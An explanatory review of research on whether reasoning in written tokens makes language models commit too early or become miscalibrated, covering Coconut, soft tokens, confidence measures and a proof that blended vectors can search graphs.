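# Does Reasoning in Words Distort a Language Model's Beliefs?

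## What counts as a model's belief, and what sampling a word does to it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Current models usually write out intermediate steps before answering a hard question, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. Chains of thought raise accuracy on many problems. They also put every step of the reasoning into words, one at a time, and the model has to continue from the words it has already written. Some researchers argue that this makes the model settle on one line of reasoning too early, drop plausible alternatives, and end up more confident in its answer than its accuracy justifies. They propose reasoning in vectors of numbers that never become words. Critics reply that trained models seldom use the vectors that way, that sampling many chains reveals uncertainty a single chain doesn't show,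 or that writing out the reasoning improves a model's estimate of its own reliability. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, called verbal overshadowing, in which describing something in words can impair later recognition of it.

### How a model writes a word

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A vocabulary may hold 100,000 of them. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for it inside the network. The network passes the embeddings of the text so far through a stack of layers, and every layer computes a new vector at each position in the text. These vectors are the hidden states. At the top of the stack the network multiplies the last hidden state, h, by a matrix W to get one score per token. A function called softmax then takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities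 that add up to one:

p = softmax(Wh)

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate the rest of the process with the question of who directed the film *Fight Club*. The program samples a token, which means it picks one at random, weighted by the probabilities. If it picks "David", it adds "David" to the text and runs the network again, and this time it may pick "Fincher". The model generates a chain of thought the same way, token by token, until it produces a special token that ends the reasoning, and then it generates the answer.

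Suppose a model is working through a detective puzzle and has written "the person with the key was". It gives "Anna" a probability of 0.6 and "Ben" 0.4, and sampling picks "Anna". The next input is the embedding of "Anna", which is the same whether Anna had 0.6 or 0.999. Ben's 0.4 is not part of that input. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) gives the most information a token can carry as the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 17 bits for 100,000 tokens. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares roughly 15 bits per token with 40,960 bits for a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers. These figures are storage capacities and don't show how much of that capacity a model uses.

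The model also keeps more than the token it samples. Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all these models, use a mechanism called attention, which lets each position read from earlier ones. As *Beyond Speedup* (2026) explains, the model keeps two vectors, a key and a value, for every past token at every layer, and reads them at each new step. Whatever the lower and middle layers computed about Ben is still stored after the model writes "Anna".

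Tirosh and colleagues point out that attention carries information only upward, from one layer at an earlier position to the next layer at a later position. In a network of forty layers, a result that emerges in layer 30 is available to layers 31 to 40 at later positions. Layers 1 to 30 can use it only if it affected which token came out. No layer sits above the last one to read its output, so later positions can't read the final list of probabilities, though they can read nearly all the work that produced it. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Biran and colleagues on questions that need two facts in sequence, where the model sometimes worked out the first fact too late to have layers left for the second. Copying the late result back into an earlier layer fixed up to 66% of those failures.

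There is direct evidence that later steps draw on the stored states. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Internal features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing those features and injecting one for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. So an earlier hidden state represented both candidates, and the model drew on that state several words later. The researchers found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

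*MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect in mathematics. The researchers trained models to reason in blocks, write a short summary of each block, and then continue with the block itself hidden. Normally, the summary's stored keys and values are computed while the full block is still in view. When the researchers recomputed them from the words of the summaries alone, accuracy on thirty competition problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. Part of that drop may have occurred because the recomputed states were of a kind absent from the model's training. In a separate test, the researchers hid a random five-digit code in a block and wrote a summary whose words had nothing to do with the code. They could still recover 60 to 70% of the digits from the summary's stored states, compared with 10% by guessing. Later steps therefore receive more information than the written words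 contain, but a test with a random code can't show whether that information includes rival hypotheses.

### Two ways to leave the word out

If the token is a bottleneck, one can feed back something richer in its place. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) use the last hidden state h directly as the next input, skipping the scores, the sampling and the embedding lookup. They call this vector a continuous thought and their system Coconut. An ordinary model has never received its own hidden states as input, so they train it to use them by replacing the written steps of example solutions with continuous thoughts, a stage at a time.

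Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, keep the probabilities and skip only the lottery. Their next input is the average of all the token embeddings, each weighted by its probability. In the puzzle above it would be

0.6 × embedding of "Anna" + 0.4 × embedding of "Ben"

This average is called a soft token, though *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for the list of probabilities and calls the average a soft input. The method needs no training because a blend of embeddings stays close to the inputs the model already handles. In practice, users drop the many improbable tokens before averaging. Both methods still give the final answer in ordinary words.

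Both are meant to produce superposition, which *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) defines as a hidden state that encodes a distribution over several candidate continuations. The paper distinguishes superposition forced on the model by blending its inputs from superposition the model learns because a task rewards it. A soft token is a blend by construction, but that doesn't guarantee that later layers will keep Anna and Ben separate and reason about each.

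### Three numbers that go by the name of belief

Words can distort a language model's beliefs only if it has some. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences, meaning degrees of confidence in propositions, but they judge the evidence inconclusive and warn that the usual measurements could miss any credences that exist. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask a more tractable question, which is whether supposing that a model has a belief helps to predict its behaviour. They gave each model 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three areas, including kidney disease screening. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. From some of the responses they inferred a single number per case, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models,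 the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

That is enough to make "belief" a usable word, as long as we say whose belief it is and when it is held. Smolin and Wilder also let models reason for a while, split the run into separate branches and questioned each branch. They found that beliefs shift appreciably during reasoning, so a model partway through a chain of thought can hold a different belief from the same model without one. The literature uses at least three quantities for a model's belief, written here in terms of a question x, a chain of thought r and an answer a.

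- P(a|x) is the probability of the answer when the model has to give it at once, with no reasoning.
- P(a|x,r) is the probability of the answer after the model has written one particular chain.
- The average over chains is the sum, over every chain the model might write, of P(r|x) × P(a|x,r). Nobody can compute it exactly, because the number of possible chains is astronomical, so researchers estimate it by sampling.

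In the detective puzzle, say the model gives Anna a probability of 0.55 when it must name the thief immediately. It then writes ten chains, seven ending with Anna as the thief and three with Ben. After each chain, the model gives 0.98 to the suspect it named. The model is nearly certain after any one chain, but its average probability for Anna across all ten is (7 × 0.98 + 3 × 0.02) / 10, or about 0.69.

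Zhang and colleagues write p(y|x) for the average over all chains, while *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) uses nearly the same symbols for the probability without reasoning, so the two are easy to confuse. They can differ in a language model because they come from different texts, one with the answer straight after the question and one with a chain in between. In textbook probability they would have to be equal. If they were always equal in a language model, sampling a chain of thought could not raise its average accuracy.

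The jump from 0.55 to 0.98 is not in itself a distortion either. The chain may contain a sound deduction that the model could not make in one pass. Or it may just end with the words "so it was Anna", which makes "Anna" a good prediction of the next word whether or not she was the thief. Welch and colleagues, who study models that answer questions about images, call this second case implicit answer conditioning. In one of their examples, the model concludes that a length is 3 inches when the correct length is 2, and its confidence in the wrong figure rises as the chain gets closer to it.

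The average over chains also supplies the formal argument for soft tokens, which Zhang and colleagues present as an approximation to it that takes less compute. The exact calculation runs the model once on "Anna" and once on "Ben", then averages the two results. Their method runs the model once on the averaged input. If the probability of Anna's guilt is 0.98 on the first branch and 0.02 on the second, and the branches are weighted 0.6 and 0.4, the exact result is about 0.60. A single run on the blend would be guaranteed to give the same figure only if the network's output were a linear function of its input. A deep network's output is not, so the accuracy of the approximation has to be measured by experiment.

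### How researchers measure confidence

Keeling and Street sort the usual techniques into three families, and *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) groups 27 methods in much the same way.

Answer-token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words of its final answer, given all the text before them. For an answer of several tokens, we multiply the token probabilities, so 0.9 for "David" and 0.95 for "Fincher" give 0.855 for the full name. Long answers therefore score lower than short ones, and many researchers correct for length. Answer-token probability is written P(a|x) when measured without a chain and P(a|x,r) when measured after one.

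Stated confidence is the number a model gives when asked how confident it is. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model sees the question and its own full response, then rates the chance that the response is correct from 0 to 100. A related measure, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the token for "true" when asked whether the answer is true or false. Welch and colleagues classify a yes-or-no version of P(True) as self-reported confidence, though they record a token probability.

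Agreement across samples can be measured without access to the model's internals. It is the share of responses that give the most common answer when the same question is asked many times. If 40 of 100 responses give "David Fincher", 35 give "Sofia Coppola" and 25 give "Quentin Tarantino", the confidence is 40%. Agreement is close to the average over chains when each chain ends in near certainty. In the puzzle, agreement would be 70% and the average 69%.

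Stated confidence is also text the model produces, and it has no such fixed relation to any of the three beliefs. Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the belief they inferred, especially in capable models. But in *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), the probabilities a model stated for its own choices differed markedly from the probabilities implied by its choices. Both results may hold, because the first concerns an unknown fact and the second concerns a preference.

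The name of a confidence measure is a poor guide to what a study measured. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "self-consistency" to mean the average stated score among the chains that reached the majority answer, while most researchers would expect it to mean the size of the majority. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists different earlier comparisons that favoured stated confidence, token probability or agreement, and shows that changing how the comparison is set up can change which measure wins, even when the answers stay the same.

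### Scoring the confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Expected calibration error is a measure of miscalibration. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use twenty bins of equal width in *Probability Is Not Enough*, for instance.

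Suppose a model gives ten answers. It has 90% confidence in five of them, of which four are right, and 60% confidence in the other five, of which two are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2. Each confidence bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 0.15.

The Brier score is calculated from individual answers, without bins. Each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong one as 0. The score is the average squared difference between these values and the stated confidence, so lower is better. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total before averaging, and a wrong one adds 0.81. For the ten answers, the average is 0.225. A model gets the best expected score when its stated confidence matches its real chance of being right. If it is right 70% of the time, a stated confidence of 70% gives an average score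 of 0.21, while 100% gives 0.30. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes how to train models on a version of the Brier score so that the confidence they express in words comes closer to their real accuracy.

Ranking is a separate virtue. A common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The same ten answers under different confidence reports show how far the scores can part company:

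| Confidence the model gives | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to five answers (four right), 60% to five (two right) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% to all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 99% to the six right answers, 96% to the four wrong | 0.378 | 0.369 | 1.00 |

The model that always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. The model that never reports less than 96% is badly overconfident, yet a user who set a threshold of 98% would accept every right answer and no wrong ones. Welch and colleagues are concerned with when a model should decline to answer, so they judge confidence mainly by how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones, and report calibration error in a supplement. Their title still refers to overconfidence, so the word can mean either poor calibration or poor ranking.

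### The charges against reasoning in words

Hao and colleagues object that having to write a definite step causes premature commitment, where the model settles on one path before it has enough information to rule out the others. Evidence for this has to show that early steps determine the answer even when later steps should have changed it.

Zhang and colleagues add that sampling a token discards the probability of every other path, so hypotheses the model still held are lost. This is correct about what enters the network's first layer, but it needs testing as a claim about the whole computation, because the model can still access most of its earlier work through attention.

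Welch and colleagues make the charge of miscalibration. They argue that after a chain, answer-token probability reflects how well the answer fits the chain more than how likely it is to be true. This could hold even if the other two charges failed. A model might keep Ben in its hidden states to the end and still put 98% on answers that are right 60% of the time. Conversely, a model might drop every suspect but one at the first word and still report accurately how often such choices are right.

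## The case that choosing words discards live alternatives

The argument that words make a model commit too early comes from the Coconut paper, released in December 2024 by Hao and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, San Diego. They also object that a network uses nearly the same amount of computation on every token, although most tokens in a chain of thought only make the sentence read properly and a few require real planning. They cite brain-imaging studies in which language regions stayed largely inactive while people reasoned.

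Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* (2025) quotes the lead author, Shibo Hao, as saying that when a model reasons in vectors instead of words, "you can maintain these uncertainties in your thoughts, and then finally answer very confidently." So Hao doesn't object to a confident answer, as long as the model has first worked through the alternatives. Hao's paper measures accuracy but doesn't test whether the model's confidence matches it.

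### Replacing written steps with vectors

One of the paper's sample questions lists about two dozen facts about invented creatures and asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The written solution has three steps:

1. Tom is a terpus.
2. Every terpus is a brimpus.
3. Every brimpus is a lempus.

Hao and colleagues take a model already trained on text in the usual way and train it on complete solutions like this one. Then they replace step 1 with a continuous thought. After the model reads the question, its last hidden state is fed back in as the next input, and the model must then write steps 2 and 3 and the answer. In the next stage, two thoughts replace the first two steps. In the stage after that, thoughts replace all three steps, and the model writes only the answer, "Tom is a lempus". The longest solutions of this kind have six steps, so the schedule has six stages after the initial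 one. For arithmetic problems, they use two thoughts per deleted step.

Training scores the network only on the text that remains. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total. The thoughts have no targets of their own, so the training data doesn't specify that the first vector should stand for "terpus". However, the calculation that traces a bad prediction back to the weights behind it can run through a vector but not through a choice between words. Errors in step 2 therefore change how the network forms the thought before it.

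Hao and colleagues stress that this objective rewards a thought for helping to predict later steps, not for compressing the sentence it replaced. If a vector that keeps two candidates open makes the later text easier to predict, training can favour that vector. The schedule also trains the network to predict the later steps of a solution when the earlier ones are missing, and it would do so whatever replaced them.

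When the trained model is in use, a special marker after the question switches it into vector mode and another switches it back to text. The researchers tried letting the model decide when to stop thinking, but found that a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well and used that.

### A test built around choosing a path

The Tom question comes from ProsQA, short for "Proof with Search Question-Answering", which the researchers built for this paper. They first used an existing test, ProntoQA, in which a model judges whether a statement follows from a list of similar rules. The wrong paths in ProntoQA are always short, so it requires little planning.

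Each ProsQA question describes a randomly generated graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows. The points are names such as Tom and invented categories such as "terpus", and each arrow is a sentence such as "Every terpus is a brimpus". The graphs average 23 points and 36 arrows, and the shortest route to the right answer averages 3.8 steps. The question offers two categories as answers, only one of which can be reached from the named individual, so guessing is right half the time.

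In the sample question, Tom is a terpus and a dumpus. The question gives no other category for a dumpus, so that branch ends immediately. A terpus is a fompus, a gerpus, a brimpus and a lorpus, and only the gerpus and brimpus branches lead to "lempus". A model that writes its solution forwards from Tom has to name one of the four before it has written anything about where any of them leads.

The sample solutions go straight to the target without listing rival branches, running into dead ends or turning back, so a model trained on them learns to state a single path. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work that trained language models to write out a search, but they don't compare Coconut with any such model. Their results therefore concern one way of reasoning in words, and probably not the best one for this task.

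### What the model predicts about Alex

In the paper's main example, the question is about someone called Alex, and the correct answer is "bompus". Alex belongs to four categories: lempus, grimpus, zhorpus and sterpus. The model trained to write its reasoning followed a path to a dead end and then wrote "Every yumpus is a rempus", a rule that is not in the question.

To find out what Coconut was doing, the researchers let it generate one continuous thought and then forced it back into text, where its training leads it to write a sentence of the form "Every A is a B". They recorded the probability it gave each category as A: 0.33 for "lempus", 0.32 for "grimpus", 0.16 for "zhorpus" and 0.01 for "sterpus". The remaining 0.18 was on other words.

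They then repeated the test with two thoughts. The candidates were now the categories two steps from Alex in the graph, and "rorpus" scored 0.87. The path to "rorpus" goes through "grimpus", which had trailed the top candidate by 0.01 in the earlier test.

The models in these experiments always wrote the most probable token. After one thought, Coconut therefore had to continue with "lempus", which had a probability of 0.33 against 0.32 for the next candidate, and the path it wrote ended at the wrong category. After two thoughts it answered correctly. This is the best illustration of the position, because the extra thought let the model avoid choosing between two almost equally probable candidates.

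Hao and colleagues interpret the sequence as a form of breadth-first search, which checks everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and so on, whereas a written chain follows one path to its end. They add that Coconut searches selectively, giving promising branches more weight and dropping poor ones early. Across the test questions, the combined probabilities of the top one, two and three candidates were clearly different after the first thought, so several candidates usually had a substantial share. These totals were closer together after the second thought, so most of the probability was on the top candidate.

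They also treat the probabilities as a value function. In programs that plan or play games, a value function estimates how promising each position is. Here it would estimate each category's chance of leading to the target. This is a reasonable description of the output because training rewards the model for writing the next correct step, so a category should get a high probability if the model's computations favour it as part of the solution.

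The output is weaker evidence about what is inside the vector. A model reasoning in text could also be split 0.33 to 0.32 between "lempus" and "grimpus" just before it writes one of them, so the split may show only that the model is undecided, not that it is following both branches at once. The second measurement is better evidence of a search, since a vector that held only "lempus" would be little help in finding a child of "grimpus". But at the second thought the network can still read the whole question through attention. The two measurements on Alex would look the same whether it carried "grimpus" forward in the first thought or worked out the route to "rorpus" from the question.

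### Why waiting would help

Delaying decisions leaves a model with more options to compare, so a preference for later decisions needs a reason. Hao and colleagues explain it by the shape of the graph. They define a category's height as its distance from the end of its branch. Sterpus leads to no other category, so its height is zero, and the model can easily rule it out as a route to "bompus", giving it 0.01. Lempus and grimpus both have a height of 2, the largest of the four, and the model could hardly distinguish between them.

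The researchers checked this across the test set. At low heights, meaning close to the ends of the branches, the model gave high probabilities to correct categories and low probabilities to incorrect ones. This difference shrank as height increased. Each further thought moves the candidates one step closer to the ends of the branches, so delaying the choice makes it easier.

The paper's main text defines height as the shortest distance to the end of a branch, but a figure caption defines it as the longest. A category with one branch that ends after one step and another that runs for five has a height of 1 by the first definition and 5 by the second. Such a category is surely hard to rule out, which suggests that the longest distance is the better measure of difficulty.

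The argument is sound on either definition, and it applies to any method that looks further ahead before choosing, not just those that use vectors. A model could get the same benefit by writing down both branches, or by following several steps of the graph inside its layers before it writes the first word.

### The accuracy results

Hao and colleagues trained a separate copy of GPT-2 for each method and each test. The third test, GSM8k, consists of primary-school arithmetic word problems. They trained all the staged models in the table by gradually removing written steps, and these models differ in what replaced those steps.

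| Model | ProsQA | ProntoQA | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 77.5% | 98.8% | 42.9% |
| Answer only, no reasoning | 76.7% | 93.8% | 16.5% |
| Coconut (staged, continuous thoughts) | 97.0% | 99.8% | 34.1% |
| Staged, pause tokens as thoughts | 96.6% | 100.0% | 24.1% |
| Staged, no thoughts | 95.5% | 99.9% | 21.6% |
| Continuous thoughts, not staged | 76.1% | 52.4% | 14.4% |

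On ProsQA, written reasoning scored barely higher than no reasoning, and Coconut scored almost 20 points higher than both. Coconut also generated only 14 tokens per question, compared with 49 for the written chain. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reran the experiment and found a similar gap, with 77.7% for written reasoning and 96.3% for Coconut's continuous thoughts.

On GSM8k, by contrast, reasoning in words scores almost nine points higher than Coconut. Arithmetic has fewer misleading paths, and each step usually depends on the result of the last one, which a written number such as "180" records exactly. Hao told Quanta Magazine that he suspected Coconut would have done better if it had learned to reason in vectors from the start, rather than being adapted from a model trained on text.

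### The same training without the thoughts

The pause-token model is the most important comparison in the table. It kept Coconut's training schedule but replaced the continuous thoughts with pause tokens. A pause token is a single learned symbol, the same for every question. It gives the network extra positions at which to compute, but it can't pass on anything about Alex or grimpuses from one step to the next. The model scored 96.6% on ProsQA. The test has 500 questions, so the difference from Coconut is about two questions, well within the variation between runs.

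The model still scored 95.5% with nothing in the gap. An earlier method from Deng and colleagues, which removes the written steps one token at a time until none remain, scored 98.2%, slightly more than Coconut. A model trained with continuous thoughts but without the staged schedule scored 76.1%, no better than one trained on answers alone. Nearly all of the 20-point gain on ProsQA therefore comes from removing the written steps gradually, rather than from the continuous thoughts that replaced them.

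Hao and colleagues report these scores and say that computational capacity may not be what limits a model on ProsQA. They also suggest an explanation that doesn't depend on continuous thoughts. Ordinary training on written solutions teaches a model to focus on the next step at the expense of later ones, and hiding the first steps makes it learn about the later ones. Their evidence is a version of Coconut trained on a mixture of stages so that it could switch to text after any number of thoughts. Even when this version used no continuous thoughts and wrote out the whole solution, it was more accurate than the ordinary chain-of-thought model and invented fewer rules.

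The same experiment also provides their best evidence against reasoning in words. As they increased the number of thoughts from zero to six, leaving fewer written steps, accuracy rose and the model less often invented a rule or ended at the wrong category. The network's weights were identical throughout, so training can't explain the difference. But each change both added a thought and removed a written step, so either could have caused the improvement.

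In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained one GPT-2 model to answer in three ways. On ProsQA, it scored 88.2% when it wrote out its reasoning, 94.2% when it used continuous thoughts, and 94.2% when it answered immediately. Writing the steps lowered this model's score by six points, as the theory of premature commitment would predict, but using continuous thoughts was no better than answering immediately.

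GPT-2 can solve a search problem without any intermediate reasoning steps, perhaps because its twelve layers leave room to trace a typical route of about four steps while it processes the question. Some questions are also easier to solve backward from the two possible answers. In the Tom example, "lempus" can be reached only from "brimpus", which can be reached from "terpus", and Tom is a terpus. The other option, "scrompus", leads back to "rorpus" and from there to two categories that don't include Tom. Working backward here requires almost no choice between branches. GPT-2 may not use this shortcut, but a high score on ProsQA doesn't require a forward search.

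Coconut may still search breadth-first. The pause-token model is a different network, and it may have learned a different method. Coconut could also search in its layers, or even in its thoughts, and have a second way to reach the answer when the thoughts are missing. A later proof shows that a model can, in principle, use a blended vector to search a graph breadth-first. But Coconut's accuracy is no evidence for such a search, because models that can't pass a vector from step to step are just as accurate. The remaining evidence is the probabilities in examples like Alex's, but Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same rising and narrowing pattern in a pause-token model.

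The training schedule may make the thoughts unnecessary on ProsQA. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026), two changes to the schedule made the model rely on its thoughts. One change was to reward the model, in the early stages, only for predicting the next step and not for the rest of the solution or the answer. The model that relied on its thoughts was slightly less accurate, scoring 93.6% compared with 97.8% before the changes.

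### Where the thoughts do carry something

The arithmetic results are better evidence that continuous thoughts help. On GSM8k, Coconut scored 34.1%, ten points more than when pause tokens replaced the continuous thoughts and over twelve more than when nothing did. Accuracy also rose as the number of thoughts per deleted step increased from zero to two, but with three it dropped slightly and training became unstable. On these problems, the network does seem to use continuous thoughts to pass on results that it needs later.

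One example suggests that a thought can hold more than one such result. The problem required the product 3 × 3 × 60. When Hao and colleagues translated the first thought into its most probable tokens, these included both "9", the result of starting with 3 × 3, and "180", the result of starting with 3 × 60. Both routes lead to 540, however, so a model that settled on either would lose nothing. Committing early is a problem only when the candidates conflict, as "lempus" and "grimpus" do, and the paper's clearest examples of conflict come from the test on which the model turned out not to need the thoughts.

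### A small and old model

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the version used in these experiments has 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. Each copy learned a single task from a fixed set of solutions. Current models write long chains of reasoning in which they can compare options and correct themselves. The 77.5% for written reasoning comes from a small model trained to recite short proofs, so we can't infer from it how much today's models lose by reasoning in words.

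The disadvantage of written reasoning on ProsQA shrinks with a larger model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe repeated the main comparison with Llama-3.2-1B, roughly ten times the size of GPT-2, and got 95.2% for written reasoning and 97.6% for Coconut. On GSM8k, written reasoning had an even bigger lead than it did with GPT-2, scoring 59.4% against 35.7%.

Hao and colleagues themselves tested two larger Llama models on GSM8k. Compared with answering immediately, continuous thoughts raised accuracy from 26.0% to 31.7% in a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 42.2% to 43.6% in one with 8 billion. They gave no score for written reasoning in either model. They suggest that larger models gain less because their much greater training on language makes the switch to vectors harder, and that models may have to learn continuous reasoning during their initial training. Luke Zettlemoyer, a computer scientist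 at the University of Washington who wasn't involved in the work, told Quanta Magazine that this is risky because models learn to reason from text written by people, and a model that stops reasoning in text may find ways of reasoning that don't help.

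## The proof that a blended thought can search a graph in fewer steps

Coconut's scores on ProsQA don't show that its vectors carry out a search, because models without such vectors score just as well. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proved mathematically the narrower claim that a network of this kind could carry out the search. Three of the six researchers had also worked on Coconut.

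### The problem and the theorem

The proof concerns directed graph reachability, which is a ProsQA question without the invented creatures. The network has to pick which of two nodes (points in the graph) can be reached from a starting node.

According to the theorem, a transformer with only two layers can do this for every graph up to a chosen size, using the same weights for all of them. A graph's diameter, D, is the number of arrows on the shortest route between the two nodes that are furthest apart. The transformer needs at most D continuous thoughts, and using more does no harm.

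For reasoning in words, Zhu and colleagues cite a figure on the order of n² steps, where n is the number of nodes. In a graph with 100 nodes and a diameter of 10, that means ten continuous thoughts against on the order of 10,000 tokens. The n² figure comes from the best known construction, which William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal published in 2023. They showed that n² steps are enough, but nobody has proved that a transformer of fixed depth needs that many. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter chain of words might do and leave a lower bound to future work, so they have not proved that reasoning in words must be slower.

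### How one vector holds a set of nodes

The construction gives every token an embedding of length one, at right angles to all the others. The dot product of two embeddings (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results) is then 1 for the same token and 0 for different tokens. A thought that stores k nodes is the sum of their embeddings, scaled back to length one:

thought = (1/√k) × (sum of the k embeddings)

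The blended thought's dot product with a node's embedding is 1/√k if the node is one of the k nodes in the blend and 0 if it isn't, so the network can recover the set exactly. This requires embeddings at right angles to each other, and a space has only as many such directions as it has dimensions. The construction uses three blocks, each at least as long as the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, every hidden state would need more than 300,000 numbers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a real network could fit the same information into fewer dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles.

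The input represents each arrow as its source, its target and a marker. The first layer only copies, using attention to put the source and the target into separate parts of the marker's vector.

The second layer searches by taking the dot product of the current thought with the source of every arrow. The product is positive if the source is in the stored set and zero otherwise. Softmax turns these products into attention weights. If the network first multiplies the products by a large enough constant, nearly all the attention is divided equally among the arrows whose sources are in the set. The layer then adds the targets of those arrows to the thought, so it follows every arrow out of the set at once.

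After that, the amounts are uneven, and the vector also contains small traces of irrelevant tokens. The last part of the layer sets every amount above a small threshold to 1 and the rest to 0, then scales the vector back to length one. The next thought is again an even blend, now of all the nodes within one more step of the start.

### A graph worked by hand

The example graph has seven nodes, A to G, and seven arrows: A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, C→E, E→F and G→E. The question is whether A leads to F or to G. The right-hand column shows a search in words that takes one branch at a time, happens to try B first and doesn't revisit D.

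| Step | Nodes stored in the thought | Weight of each | Search in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1.00 | A |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 | B |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 | D, a dead end |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.41 | back to B |
| 4 | finished | | back to A |
| 5 | | | C |
| 6 | | | E |
| 7 | | | F |

At the second step, A, B and C each have a weight of 0.58 in the thought. Five arrows start from those nodes, and each gets a fifth of the attention. Two of them lead to D and one to E, so the layer adds 0.23 of D and 0.12 of E. Both exceed the threshold for a graph of this size, which is about 0.04, so all five nodes end up with a weight of 0.45.

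To get the answer, the network appends another marker to the input. The first layer copies the last thought into the marker's vector, and the second layer adds the two candidates. Every node in the set has a value of 1, and each candidate gets 1 more. F therefore has 2, while G and the other nodes have 1, so the network outputs F.

The search in words took seven moves instead of three, but it would have taken three if it had tried C and then E first. A chain of words also doesn't have to follow one branch at a time. It could list the nodes in order of distance, "B, C, D, E, F", without ever turning back. A proof of the missing lower bound would have to settle, among other things, whether a shallow transformer can perform each step of such a listing reliably.

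The thought stores places but not the routes to them, so the second thought contains E but doesn't record that E came from C. If a network needed the route, it could work backwards through the earlier thoughts, which remain available through attention. The thought also doesn't store probabilities, because the threshold makes all the weights equal. In the detective puzzle, this construction would keep both Anna and Ben but lose their probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

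The theorem concerns only which token scores highest, so it implies nothing about calibration. After scaling, F scores 0.60 and G scores 0.30, and a softmax over these two gives F a probability of only 57%. Multiplying the output matrix by a large enough constant would bring that probability arbitrarily close to 100% without changing any answer.

### How short could a chain of words be?

Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, come closer to a lower bound. They treat a problem as a set of small calculations, some of which need the results of others. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes seven additions, but only three rounds if independent additions happen at the same time. Xu and Sato prove that a chain of words can solve such a problem in a number of steps proportional to the number of calculations. Continuous reasoning can solve it in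 a number of steps proportional to the number of rounds, but in their construction the network has to grow with the number of calculations.

They also prove a limit on reasoning in words, using a sequence of problem classes called TC⁰, TC¹, TC² and so on. A problem is in TCᵏ if a circuit with a reasonable number of components can solve it in about (log n)ᵏ layers for an input of size n. With (log n)ᵏ steps, continuous reasoning can solve every problem in TCᵏ, while a chain of words can solve only problems in the class below. This gives continuous reasoning an advantage only if the two classes differ, which is a standard assumption that nobody has proved.

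Reachability is in TC¹, so a large enough network can solve it in about log n continuous steps. If reachability is not in TC⁰, log n words are too few. But this rules out only very short chains of words. With (log n)² steps, the limit on what words can compute rises to TC¹, which includes reachability, so the result doesn't exclude a chain of that length.

Xu and Sato also trained models on graph connectivity problems of size 32. For the continuous side they used looped transformers, which feed all their hidden states back through the same layers, because these were easier to train than Coconut. The looped model reached 95.8% accuracy with four loops and 99.0% with six. Written chains reached 88.2% with 32 steps and 100% with 64. Written chains therefore took about ten times as many steps as the looped model, but far fewer than 32², or 1,024. One problem size can't show how the number of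 steps grows, but the result suggests that n² overestimates how many steps written chains need.

Another of their theorems shows an advantage of reasoning in words. Some quantities, such as the number of ways to make certain logical formulas true, are hard to compute exactly but easy to estimate from random trials. Sampling a word discards information about the alternatives, but it also provides the randomness a model needs to run such trials as it reasons. Coconut's thoughts contain no randomness, so the same question always produces the same ones. Written chains can therefore handle some problems that continuous thoughts can't, on the further unproved assumption that random methods can approximate some counts that no efficient deterministic method can.

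### What the trained network looked like

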